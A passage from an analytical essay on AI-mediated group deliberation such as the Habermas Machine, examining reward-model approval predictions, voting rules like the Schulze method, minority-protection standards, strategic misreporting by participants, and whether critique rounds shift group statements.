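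| Method | Perplexity for the worst-served member (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Search piece by piece, keeping the four best partial texts | 2.87 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with prompted Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The ordering is weak evidence of which text people would prefer, because no participant rated any of the texts. The search method optimised the same figure that the table reports, and the same Llama model wrote and scored the statements in every row but the last. Chinchilla wrote the original machine's statements, and Blair and Larson accept that this may explain its poor score. The results do show that a system can easily raise predicted approval while real approval remains unknown.

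Letting models stand in for the members altogether would be riskier still. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and recreated each with language-model agents, giving every agent the answer that one participant had held beforehand. In two checks that Shao ran after seeing the results, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by about 34 percentage points with a model in ordinary chat mode and about 44 in a mode that reasons before answering. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the agents could not have memorised the answer, the groups of reasoning agents agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. A logic puzzle is very different from a political question such as the voting age, but anyone who proposed to skip the members' real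 votes because a model could predict them would have to show that models do not overstate consensus on political statements too.

### Whose approval the model predicts well

The simulated election gives every member one vote, but it treats members equally only if the reward model predicts all of them about equally well. Tessler and colleagues compare a badly predicted member to a voter with a confusing ballot paper. They cite research suggesting that language models may be less accurate about people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in another language. Predictions could also be less accurate for people who find it hard to put their views into words. Tessler and colleagues raise unequal accuracy as a concern but have not measured it for the Habermas Machine.

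A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a member prefers one of two drafts, and the model predicts this correctly with probability p. The predicted vote helps the member's real preference with probability p and harms it with probability 1 − p, so its average effect is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the model is right 80 per cent of the time about four members, each of their predicted votes is worth 0.6. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time about the fifth, who writes in a dialect that was rare in the training data, that vote is worth 0.2. The fifth member then has a third of the influence of each of the others, even though all votes are counted equally. These percentages are invented, but whenever accuracy differs, the members predicted less accurately lose influence. The real vote on the four surviving statements makes up for some of this loss, but it can't bring back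 a draft that the fifth member would have liked and the predicted votes eliminated.

The model may predict approval less accurately for some groups than for others. The training participants came from a crowdsourcing site, and people over 65 were under-represented. In 2022 Bakker and colleagues also dropped the training ratings of about a third of participants because they had rated the same statements too differently on two occasions. This was a reasonable check on attention, but if people with weaker English were more likely to fail it, the model learned least about some of the people whose ratings it most needed. However, the virtual citizens' assembly had a representative sample, and its members endorsed their statements about as strongly as other participants did. That is reassuring about the average member, but predictions could still be poor for a small group.

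Language models have shown a related weakness when summarizing opinions. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 1,000 Americans gave their opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives, and all of them said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Summaries by 18 language models represented the self-described minority less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst models were 0.07 apart in overall score. Randomly chosen groups of similar size differed by no more than 0.002, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the scores came from the trained model with the moderate correlation, and its errors on unusual opinions could account for part of the gap. Summarizing 1,000 opinions is also much harder than writing a statement for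 five people.

The self-described minority often wrote with less confidence, in phrases such as "I'm not sure", which may be one reason the summaries passed over them. Similarly, in a discussion of the voting age, a member might oppose votes at 16 but say they could change their mind if schools taught politics properly. That condition indicates where more reflection could lead. Training a reward model on immediate rankings doesn't particularly encourage it to give the condition weight, so it may treat the member as simply opposed.

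Tessler and colleagues suggest several remedies. The system could show members its predictions and let them correct mistakes, or ask a further question when its prediction for someone is uncertain. It could also use a range of possible rankings for each person, so that a doubtful guess would not count as a certain one. Letting members correct the predictions would partly satisfy the critics whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses, who want participants to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. But few people would want to check rankings of 16 drafts in a fifteen-minute session. Members already rank four statements themselves, so organisers could start more simply by comparing those rankings with the predicted ones and publishing the accuracy separately by age, first language and dialect.

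## How a voting rule picks the statement

The Habermas Machine applies the same voting rule to the predicted rankings and to the members' own. If all five members rank the same statement first, any sensible rule will pick it. The choice of rule matters when members disagree, which is when a group most needs a mediator.

### The Schulze method

The rule is the Schulze method, named after Markus Schulze, and it needs only rankings. It works like this:

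1. For each pair of drafts, count how many members rank each one above the other. The draft with more members on its side beats the other, and that number of members is the strength of the win.
2. If one draft beats all the others, it is the winner.
3. If no draft does, look for chains of wins, such as A beating B and B beating C. A chain is only as strong as its weakest win.
4. For each pair, compare the strongest chain from A to B with the strongest chain from B back to A. The draft with the stronger chain outranks the other. A draft that no other draft outranks wins.

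The last two steps are needed because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank three drafts. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every draft loses once. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A outranks C. A also outranks B, because its direct win has a strength of 6 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only 5. A therefore wins, which in effect sets aside the narrowest of the three majorities.

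Separately, majorities can be inconsistent about linked claims. When five members rank three drafts, a circle always ends in a tie because five members are too few to make two of the wins stronger than the third. A small group therefore also needs a tie-break.

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method is inherently majoritarian. If three members out of five put the same draft first, it wins, however much the other two dislike it. Minority opinions did have measurable weight in the Habermas Machine's winning statements on average across many groups, but that doesn't protect the minority in any particular group.

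### Near-copies among the drafts

When one model writes sixteen drafts from the same five opinions, several will probably be nearly identical. Many voting rules handle near-duplicates badly. Suppose three members favour a voting age of 16 and two oppose it, and the model has written three nearly identical drafts in favour and one against. Under plurality voting, where each member votes for their favourite draft, the three supporters might each choose a different one, and the draft against would win with two votes.

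Under the Borda count, copies of a draft can help it instead. Each member's ranking gives a draft one point for every draft below it. With one draft in favour and one against, the draft in favour wins by 3 points to 2. If a slightly worse copy of the draft against is added, and everyone ranks it just below the original, the draft against wins with 7 points to 6 for the draft in favour and 2 for the copy, although nobody has changed their mind.

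The Schulze method avoids both problems because it is independent of clones. Drafts are clones if no member ranks any other draft between them. Adding a clone cannot change whether one of the clones wins, or which other draft wins if none of them does. In both examples, every draft in favour beats every draft against by 3 to 2, however many copies there are. According to Chooi and colleagues, this is why the developers of the Habermas Machine chose the method.

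The protection covers only exact clones. If even one member ranks another draft between two paraphrases, the paraphrases no longer count as clones. Chooi and colleagues cite an election in which near-clones changed the Schulze result. Language models write paraphrases far more often than exact copies, so near-clones are probably the usual case.

Chooi and colleagues also doubt that the number of copies should always be irrelevant. A model might write 99 neutral summaries that members see no difference between, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, independence of clones ensures that it wins. Chooi and colleagues would let the minority block it because the model so rarely produces such a text. Their argument is convincing for an insult, but counting copies also gives whoever trains the model influence over the result. If the model rarely defended some unpopular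 position, that position would be easy to block too. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the model's mix of drafts broadly acceptable.

### Adding up ratings instead

The 2022 precursor combined its predicted ratings with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group. If u₁ to uₙ are the scores of n members, the utilitarian function is their average:

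W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The Rawlsian function is the lowest score:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

It takes its name from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off. Both functions belong to a family with one adjustable number, α, which measures how much inequality matters:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Setting α to 0 gives the average. As α rises, low scores count for more, and as it goes to infinity only the lowest score counts. When α is 1, the rule uses the formula's limit, which is the nth root of the product of the scores, known as the Bernoulli-Nash function.

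Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of function made a difference to real people. Their system selected drafts under the utilitarian, Bernoulli-Nash and Rawlsian functions, and participants rated the results. Each function's drafts should have scored best on the measure that function maximizes, such as the average rating for the utilitarian function or the minimum rating for the Rawlsian one. None had this advantage, and neither average nor minimum agreement differed reliably between the functions. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, the least satisfied member was, contrary to expectation, happier with the utilitarian drafts than with the Rawlsian ones.

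Bakker and colleagues suspect that the utilitarian version already raised the lowest ratings, leaving the other versions little to add. Prediction errors are another likely reason. Averaging five predictions lets some of the errors cancel out, whereas the minimum depends on a single prediction, which may be the lowest only because the model misjudged that person. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter much. The rule can still decide the outcome when the drafts differ sharply.

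### One group and three texts

Suppose the three supporters and two opponents of lowering the voting age to 16 have three texts to choose from. The majority text calls for lowering the age, the minority text calls for keeping it at 18, and a bland text says young people deserve to be heard and any change needs care. Members rate each text from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Majority text | Bland text | Minority text |
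|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three supporters | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Each of the two opponents | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum | 23 | 25 | 17 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The bland text has both the highest sum and the highest minimum, so the utilitarian and Rawlsian functions both select it. The Schulze method picks the majority text, which beats each of the others by 3 to 2.

The two welfare functions differ in how highly members must rate the bland text for it to win. If all five members give it the same rating, it has the highest sum only when that rating is above 4.6. It has the highest minimum even when that rating is 2, which means they disagree with it. A group using the Rawlsian function could therefore end up with a statement that nobody supports.

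Now suppose one of the three supporters has doubts and comes to prefer the bland text to both of the others, so the group is split 2–1–2. The bland text beats the majority text 3 to 2 with the votes of this member and the two opponents, and it beats the minority text 3 to 2 with the votes of this member and the two remaining supporters. The Schulze method now picks the bland text too. The table below adds a group with four supporters and one opponent, and assumes the doubtful member rates the bland text 7 and the other two texts 4.

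| Split | Schulze method | Highest sum | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | Majority text | Majority text (29 to 25) | Bland text |
| 3–2 | Majority text | Bland text (25 to 23) | Bland text |
| 2–1–2 | Bland text | Bland text (27 to 20) | Bland text |

Whether the least objectionable text wins therefore depends on both the voting rule and how the group is split. The Schulze method makes a bland winner less likely when one side has a majority, but it doesn't rule one out. If five people split 2–2–1 among three firm texts and all rank a bland fourth text second, the bland text beats each of the others head-to-head without any first-place votes.

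The change from 3–2 to 2–1–2 also shows how fragile a result can be. Only one member changed their mind, about an opinion they had formed in a few minutes. Even a perfectly fair rule would have given different results before and after that change. The shift among Republicans in Dallas on refugees was bigger than one member in five.

### Letting minorities block a text

The proportional veto core, the standard that Chooi and colleagues propose for common ground, gives a different result in the 3–2 group. Two of the five members can block a text if they both prefer more than 60 per cent of the alternatives to it. The two opponents prefer two of the three texts (67 per cent) to the majority text, so they can block it. The three supporters can block the minority text. No group can block the bland text, so it is the only one that passes.

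In the 4–1 group, the single opponent is too small a share to block the majority text, while the four supporters can block the bland one. The standard therefore protects larger minorities more, which seems fair. But in the 3–2 group it selects the least objectionable text. If a statement meets the standard, we know that no sizeable group has been overridden, but not whether the statement has much content or whether anyone would agree with it after more thought.

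To find a text that passes, Chooi and colleagues draw many drafts from a model, then repeatedly pick a member at random and delete the draft that this member likes least, until one is left. They prove that this works with a high probability of the organiser's choosing, up to a small allowance ε. A coalition could block the surviving draft only if its members preferred more than this share of everything the model might write:

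1 − (coalition's share of the group) + ε

The number of drafts needed depends on ε and the chosen probability, not on the size of the group. For ε = 0.1 and a probability of 95 per cent, the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 drafts and almost as many questions to members. About 30 drafts would be enough to include a suitable text with that probability, and the rest are needed to identify it in the worst case. Five people can't answer thousands of questions in a short session, so a group that wanted the full guarantee would have to rely on predicted answers, and the guarantee would then depend on how accurate those predictions were.

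Far fewer drafts were enough in tests with simulated voters. A language model played 100 different people and ranked 100 statements on each of six political topics. Chooi and colleagues then gave each voting rule the rankings of 20 voters over 20 statements and calculated how large an allowance its winner needed in order to pass the test for all 100 voters and statements. Zero is best. These are the averages for abortion, one of the most divisive topics:

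| Rule | Average allowance needed |
|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.0008 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |
| A statement chosen at random | 0.0609 |

Chooi and colleagues point out that the Schulze method needs an allowance about ten times as large as the veto method, but the allowance is still very small, at 0.01 on one topic and 0.004 or less on the other five. Plurality did badly, worse than choosing at random. The Schulze method could override a minority, as the 3–2 example shows, but it seldom did so by much among these simulated voters. It may do so by more in real groups of five, because a small group often has just two sides, while the simulated voters had many positions to choose from. The Borda count did slightly better than Schulze here, but it would be risky for a system whose drafts include near-copies.

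The same tests give a reason to hold a vote at all. When Chooi and colleagues asked a language model to write a common-ground statement, the result was often about as acceptable to a mixed population as the Schulze winner. But when every simulated voter was conservative, the model's statements on abortion needed allowances of between 0.11 and 0.28, depending on how much it was told about the voters, while the veto method needed 0.0013. The model's statements probably reflected the views of an average person rather than those of this group.

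### Several statements instead of one

Another way to avoid overriding a minority is to choose several statements instead of one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a system that writes a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the group. In the 3–2 example, a slate of two could contain the majority text for the three supporters and the minority text for the two opponents, which is as equal a split as five people allow. Everyone would have a statement they rated 7, so nobody would need the bland one.

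Their guarantee is called balanced justified representation. A slate of k statements for n people meets this standard if each statement can be matched to n/k people, rounded up or down, so that no group of at least n/k people has a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if all its members would rate some possible text at or above a certain level, but each of them is matched to a statement they rate below that level. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs at least 20 people to have a valid complaint.

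The method builds the slate one statement at a time. With 100 people, it looks for the text whose 20th-highest rating would be as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside and repeats the process with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that the slate will meet the standard if a language model can predict without error how anyone would rate any text and can always find the best text for a given number of people. A model that can take in only an eighth of the group at a time might need impractically many requests in the worst case. But if people's preferences are reasonably regular, random samples are very likely to be enough, and the sample size needed does not depend on the size of the group.

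No model does either task perfectly, so Fish and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4o predicted ratings. The data came from 100 Americans who had answered several questions about abortion in detail and rated five statements. Given a person's answers and four of the ratings, the model predicted the fifth with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. The model had much more information about each person than the single paragraph that a Habermas Machine participant writes.

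The researchers then used the system to write five statements from the 100 people's answers. They showed the statements to a new sample of 100 Americans and matched these people to the statements in equal groups. Of the new sample, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is good evidence because the judges were real people who had not supplied the opinions. But they judged the statements against the views they held at the time, and the researchers didn't ask whether more information would change those views.

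Fish and colleagues also considered a standard under which several statements could jointly represent a person. They rejected it partly because it would lead to slates of vague, inoffensive statements. Their system is therefore less likely to produce bland texts, but a slate describes where a group disagrees and how many people are on each side, rather than what the group could agree on.

The sequel to *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) allows for imperfect models and limits the total length of the slate. A longer statement now needs more supporters. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the majority's view should take up nine-tenths of the words. Equal space would mislead readers about how common each view was.

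The new guarantee gets weaker as the model's errors get larger. A complaint counts only if the group making it is larger than before by a factor of

1 / (γμ)

and if every member's matched statement falls short of the level that the alternative would reach by more than

2β + δ

Here β is the largest error in a predicted rating, and δ is how far the model's texts may fall short in rating. γ is the smallest share of possible supporters that its texts attract, and μ accounts for the model writing less than the word limit allows. Suppose β and δ are both 1 point, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1. Then it takes 25 people instead of 20 to make a complaint, and each must be more than 3 points worse off.

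That is a large allowance on the six-point scale in Boehmer and colleagues' tests. If some predictions were wrong by 2 points, the allowance would be 5 points, and since no two ratings on the scale are more than 5 points apart, the guarantee would rule out nothing. Fish and colleagues found an average error of about 1 point, which makes some errors of 2 points very likely. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other method could guarantee a smaller rating allowance for every group just large enough to deserve a statement, so only better predictions would reduce it.

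In practice their system did better than the worst case. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of about 160 words. Its slates had average scores of 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6, higher than those of all four alternatives on every dataset, although not every difference was statistically significant. When the researchers tried other possible statements, 5 to 19 per cent gave some group a valid complaint about the system's slate, compared with 13 to 68 per cent for the alternatives' slates.

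But GPT-4o gave these scores, and none of the people who wrote the reviews or suggestions saw the slates. The researchers used different instructions for scoring than for building the slates, so that the test would not reuse the predictions that built them. The two sets of predicted ratings correlated only weakly. That makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one set must be a poor guide to what people think.

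### A lottery over statements

Blair and Larson instead offer a guarantee for a system that draws the group statement at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. Suppose there are only two texts, and each member of the 3–2 group values their own side's text at 1 and the other at 0. The method would give the majority text a 60 per cent chance and the minority text a 40 per cent chance.

They prove that such a lottery is in the "ex-ante core", which means that it is fair before the draw in the following sense. A coalition has a valid objection if it can find another lottery for which

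(coalition's share of the group) × (member's expected value from the new lottery) ≥ (member's expected value from the current lottery)

holds for all its members, and the left side is strictly greater for at least one. The three supporters make up 60 per cent of the group. If they chose their own text with certainty, the left side would be 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is exactly what they already expect, so they have no valid objection. The method finds such a lottery by maximising the product of everyone's expected values.

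A bland text can still win. If we use the ratings from the earlier table as values, the product is highest when the bland text has a 100 per cent chance of being chosen. Without such a compromise, the lottery is fair but could be hard to accept, because two times in five the group would have to publish a statement that most of its members strongly reject.

Another limitation is that Blair and Larson measure a statement's value to a member by the probability that a language model, given the member's opinion, would write it. The guarantee therefore applies to the model's estimate of what members value. It also covers only the statements that the system considers. They checked the result on an artificial example with 81 possible statements. No coalition had a valid objection to their lottery, however polarised the simulated members were. Coalitions did have valid objections to a lottery that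 gave every statement an equal chance, and to choosing the statement with the highest total value. This confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how people would react.

They have no fairness guarantee for a single statement, which is what most groups want. They produce one with their piece-by-piece search, which follows the Rawlsian function. They recognise that a system choosing one word at a time in this way might hedge, since a vague word is often the safest next step. Searching several words ahead could let the system find a controversial claim and a qualification that makes the claim acceptable. The idea is sensible, but no participant rated the results, so we don't know whether people would find them less vague.

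### What a member could gain by misreporting

All these rules rely on what members report, and members may get a result they prefer by reporting dishonestly. This is easiest when the rule adds up ratings. In the 3–2 group, the bland text won by 25 to 23. If one of the majority text's three supporters rates the bland text 1 instead of 5, its total falls to 21 and the majority text wins. The two opponents could respond by each rating the bland text 7 instead of 5, which would bring it back to 25. After a few rounds of this, the ratings would reflect how determined members were to win and very little of what they thought of the texts.

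Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason for using rankings. Adding up ratings also assumes that a 7 from one person means as much as a 7 from another, which they consider questionable. With the Schulze method, nobody in the 3–2 group can gain by lying about their ranking, because the three supporters already get their favourite text and the two opponents can't outvote them.

Rankings do not always remove the problem. In the group of nine whose majorities formed a cycle, A won, and the three people who had ranked the drafts B, C, A got their last choice. If they had pretended to prefer C to B, C would have beaten both A and B by 5 to 4, and they would have got their second choice. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain this way under any rule that picks one winner from three or more options without chance, unless the rule always lets the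 same voter decide the winner or prevents some options from ever winning.

To use this trick, the three would need to know roughly how the other six would vote. Members of a Habermas Machine group don't see one another's rankings, so they would have to guess, and a wrong guess could leave them worse off. In the 2–1–2 group, suppose the doubtful member prefers the majority text to the minority text. The two remaining supporters might try to defeat the bland text by ranking it last. That would tie the majority text, which they rate 7, with the minority text, which they rate 1. If a coin toss broke the tie, the outcome would be worth 4 to them on average, less than the bland text, which they rate 5.

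Members could probably cheat more effectively through their written opinions, because the Habermas Machine uses these both to write the drafts and to predict the votes. For example, a member might think 16 is too young to vote but be open to votes at 16 in local elections. If this member leaves out the concession and flatly refuses, the model is less likely to draft that compromise and will probably predict that the member would rank it low. The predicted votes could then eliminate the compromise before anyone sees it. This could also backfire, since a forceful opinion still counts as only one vote and the member might lose a compromise they would have liked.

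Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input. They think that its complexity makes the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict, but that some people might learn to manipulate it with repeated use. They recommend adversarial testing, along with research on how to detect insincere opinions and encourage honest ones. They also ask whether people would take part in good faith if there were real political stakes. The experiments can't settle that, because participants had little reason to lie when no policy depended on the result.

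If members started writing strategically, they would probably first leave out their concessions and conditions, which are the best clues to what they might accept after more thought.

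## Whether critiques change the statement

In the second round, the Habermas Machine works from the question, the members' original opinions, the winning statement and the members' critiques of it. The reward model now predicts each member's ranking from both their opinion and their critique. The system again returns four statements for the members to vote on.

A critique can contain information that an opinion can't, because it responds to a particular text. Suppose the first winning statement suggests trying votes at 16 in local elections. A member who hadn't thought of this won't have mentioned it in their opinion, so the critique is their first chance to say whether they could accept it. Critiques are also the closest members come to answering one another. But they are private, so a member whose objection has no effect can't find out whether anyone else shared it.

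### One group's revision

In the session on compulsory voting that *habermas machine* summarises, the critiques had little effect. The first winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but was mainly against it, and proposed raising turnout without coercion. The revised statements all changed only minor details. One member, Participant 1, stopped taking part during the critique phase and still disagreed with the majority at the end. The other four agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote.

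The explainer doesn't quote the critiques, so we can only judge them by their results. If members objected to details, the machine seems to have addressed some of their objections. It did not soften the statement's opposition to compulsion, and any objection that Participant 1 made in favour of fines had no visible effect. That may have been reasonable, since a revision that moved towards fines would probably have lost the vote. But the member with the most to object to was also the one who left, and the machine can only respond to objections that members submit.

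In an invented example, the voting-age group's first winning statement says the voting age should stay at 18 for now. One member objects that it leaves out 16-year-olds who pay tax, another wants a trial in local elections, and a third wants to delete "for now". The revision adds a sentence about tax, which meets the first objection. It weakens the request for a trial by saying only that councils "might consider" one, and it keeps "for now". Members would have to compare the two texts line by line to notice all this. Organisers could make it easier by returning each revision with a list of the objections and how the machine handled each one.

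### Whether members prefer the revision

In the three main cohorts, which together completed 1,047 rounds, members chose the revised statement over the initial winning statement 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time. Tessler and colleagues found that the preference held after they controlled for length. Members of the virtual citizens' assembly preferred the revised statements too.

Minority members can't account for all of this. In groups that began divided, they made up 29 per cent of the members on average. Even if every one of them chose the revision, about half of the majority must have done so too for the total to reach 66 per cent:

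(66 − 29) / (100 − 29) ≈ 52 per cent

This figure is rough because the 66 per cent also covers the quarter or so of rounds that had no minority.

People might also prefer a revised statement because they saw it last, or because they value what they have worked on, which psychologists call effort justification. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, but the machine had used the critiques for only some of these. Members had put in the same effort for both kinds of statement and read them at the same stage of the session. They still ranked the critique-based statements higher, and the difference remained after controlling for length, so effort and order can't fully explain the preference.

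They may be part of it. The coefficient for this effect was 0.34. If it is on the same scale as the paper's endorsement results, using the critiques multiplied the odds of a better ranking by about 1.4. A 66 per cent preference means odds of nearly 2 to 1. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the effect of the critiques themselves looks smaller than the overall preference for revisions.

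It is also unclear why the critiques helped. The obvious explanation is that the machine addressed some of the objections. But a critique also gives the reward model a second paragraph about each member, and Blair and Larson's small test on abortion opinions suggested that predictions improve with more text. Members might have liked the new statements just as much if they had spent the same few minutes writing more about their own views. Researchers could test this by asking some groups to do this instead of writing critiques.

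### Placing statements on a line

To find out whose views the revisions reflected, Tessler and colleagues measured where each text stood between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. They used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 768 in this case, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they embedded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed. They then scored every opinion and group statement by where it fell along the line between the two. If t, a and d are the embeddings of the text, the agreeing sentence and the disagreeing sentence, the score can be written as

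position = (t − d) · (a − d) / |a − d|²

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. On this scale the disagreeing sentence scores 0 and the agreeing sentence scores 1.

The scores of members' opinions correlated at 0.64 with the ratings the same people had given the proposal before the session, so the scores account for about 41 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The scores are good enough for averages over many groups, but the score of any one opinion could be well off. About 96 per cent of the group statements scored within the range of their own members' opinions, as one would expect of compromises.

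Tessler and colleagues then treated each statement's score as a weighted average of the opinions' scores and estimated the best-fitting weights, which add up to 1. They counted people as a minority if their first rating of the proposal was on the less popular side of neutral. Minority members had a combined weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched their average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements, with a standard error of 0.03.

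The change is real but small. Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on the line and the minority's average 0.2. The first statement and the revision would then score

0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.63

0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.58

The revision moved 7 per cent of the distance between the two sides. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority and draws criticism from the minority, and that the machine then adjusts the text to suit the critics. This is plausible, since people who like a statement have less to say against it. But the minority's weight of 0.36 is an average, as Chooi and colleagues note, and it would be the same if the minority had a weight of 0.72 in half the groups and none in the other half.

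### What the line leaves out

A scale between two opposing positions can't properly represent a new option. Investing in turnout was the most original idea in the compulsory voting statement, but on a scale from compulsory to voluntary voting it would count mainly as opposition to compulsion. A proposal to trial votes at 16 in local elections might score about halfway between lowering the voting age and keeping it, but so might a sentence that proposes nothing and says only that there are good arguments on both sides.

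Vague wording is a bigger problem for the minority-weight result because it could produce the same numbers. Suppose the first winning statement is that the voting age should stay at 18, and after critiques the machine replaces it with a statement that any change needs care. The score moves towards the middle and the minority's estimated weight goes up, even though the revision contains none of the minority's arguments.

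A method for measuring ambiguity could help to separate the two. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask raters whether a text permits or prohibits various concrete actions, and count the text as ambiguous if the answers conflict. If x is the average judgement that the text permits an action, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the ambiguity for that action is

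4x(1 − x)

An action's score is 0 if all the raters clearly agree and 1 if they split evenly. If 21 out of 30 clearly say yes and the rest clearly say no, it is 0.84. The text's score is the average over all the actions.

Dong and colleagues applied this to 612 winning statements from the virtual citizens' assembly, on eight questions such as the minimum wage. Language models generated the actions and acted as the raters. In groups that began divided, the more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of members who disagreed changed only modestly. Vague wording seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. They also found no reliable sign that ambiguous proposals appealed more to both sides in four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria. These results are some evidence against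 the suspicion that the Habermas Machine gets its high endorsement by being vague.

This evidence is indirect, though. In a test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human raters' scores, and Dong and colleagues did not repeat the check on the British statements. One of the simulated raters for the question about British prisons was a homeowner in Michigan, because the instructions didn't mention the UK. All 612 statements had won their group's vote, so the comparison leaves out any vague drafts that members rejected.

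Dong and colleagues pooled the first statements with the revised ones. Comparing each revision with the statement it replaced would show whether critiques tend to make the text vaguer. This would be easy, because they have already scored both on the same scale.

### Whether more rounds would settle the text

The Habermas Machine experiments ended after one round of critiques, although Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the process could continue to a preset stopping point. In 2024 they took members' preference for the revised statements as a sign that the machine was finding common ground rather than swinging between the majority's view and the minority's. One revision is too few to tell, because a swing would show up only in the next round, after the majority had criticised a text that had moved towards the minority.

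Even if nobody changed their mind, the statement might never stop changing, because majority preferences among successive versions could form a cycle. Ranking all the earlier winners together at the end would at least let the group choose among them.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, ran five rounds with language-model agents in place of people. The agents represented Swiss lawmakers from six parties, and drew on the lawmakers' votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. The agents from each party worked on a joint statement about each of twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent first wrote a position that matched its lawmaker's recorded vote, and this stayed fixed throughout. A round went like this:

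1. A mediator model wrote four candidate statements, each of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).
2. Every agent commented on what each candidate got right, left out and distorted, and gave a one-sentence verdict.
3. The system converted the verdicts into ratings from 1 to 5 and adopted the candidate with the highest average.
4. The mediator used the agents' comments on that candidate to write the next four.

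Gudiño-Rosero divided each party's lawmakers into factions by how they had voted, and counted a faction as covered if its agents rated a statement at least 3.75 on average. The statements often covered more factions than the party's own press release, mainly for left and centre parties. But these results average all five rounds together, so they don't show that the text was settling by the fifth. The design didn't ensure that it would settle, because the system chose only among the four new candidates and could replace a statement with a less popular one.

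Wider coverage may also reduce detail. In one published example, the centrist party Die Mitte opposed a climate fund. Its press release said the fund could cost up to 9.5 billion francs a year. The agents' statement added arguments about duplicated funding and pressure on the cantons but contained no figures.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a similar tension on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. They argue that a statement must stay near what all the agents share to feel close to each of them, which pushes it towards generic language. Two language models rated the platform's winning statements at 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a model told simply to be specific got 3.9 and 2.9. It is less clear how much support the specific statements lost, because the two judges disagreed. When they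 compared these statements with a plain summary from the agents' point of view, one judge preferred the specific statement in 26 per cent of clear verdicts and the other in 87 per cent.

Simulated participants are useful for testing the procedure itself. Because the Swiss agents' positions were fixed, any change in the statement had to come from the mediator and the feedback, and researchers can easily repeat such a test. Real groups could also give feedback in this form, with members marking what a statement left out or distorted. That would make it much easier to check which objections the machine had addressed.

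But simulations can't show how people would respond to a third or fourth revision. Real members might think of new objections, change their minds, or agree just to finish. No Swiss lawmaker rated any of the statements. Agents may also be too easy to satisfy. Shao found that language-model groups overstated consensus on a logic puzzle. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). There were only 33 interview-based opinions, but in one deliberation 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. A statement will probably seem settled sooner among agents like these than among the people they represent.

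Habermolt also gives a hint of what happens when people can revise indefinitely. Users can correct their agent's opinion at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents ever revised one, so a text can stay the same because nobody is checking it.

Eliminating objections may be the wrong goal for rounds of critique. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. It might be better to stop once a group prefers its previous statement to the latest revision, and to publish the remaining objections with the text.

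## How participants' opinions change

Group members can endorse a compromise without changing their minds about the question. To see whether participants' opinions changed, Tessler and colleagues asked them just before and just after each session how much they agreed with a position on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high".

### The group agreement score

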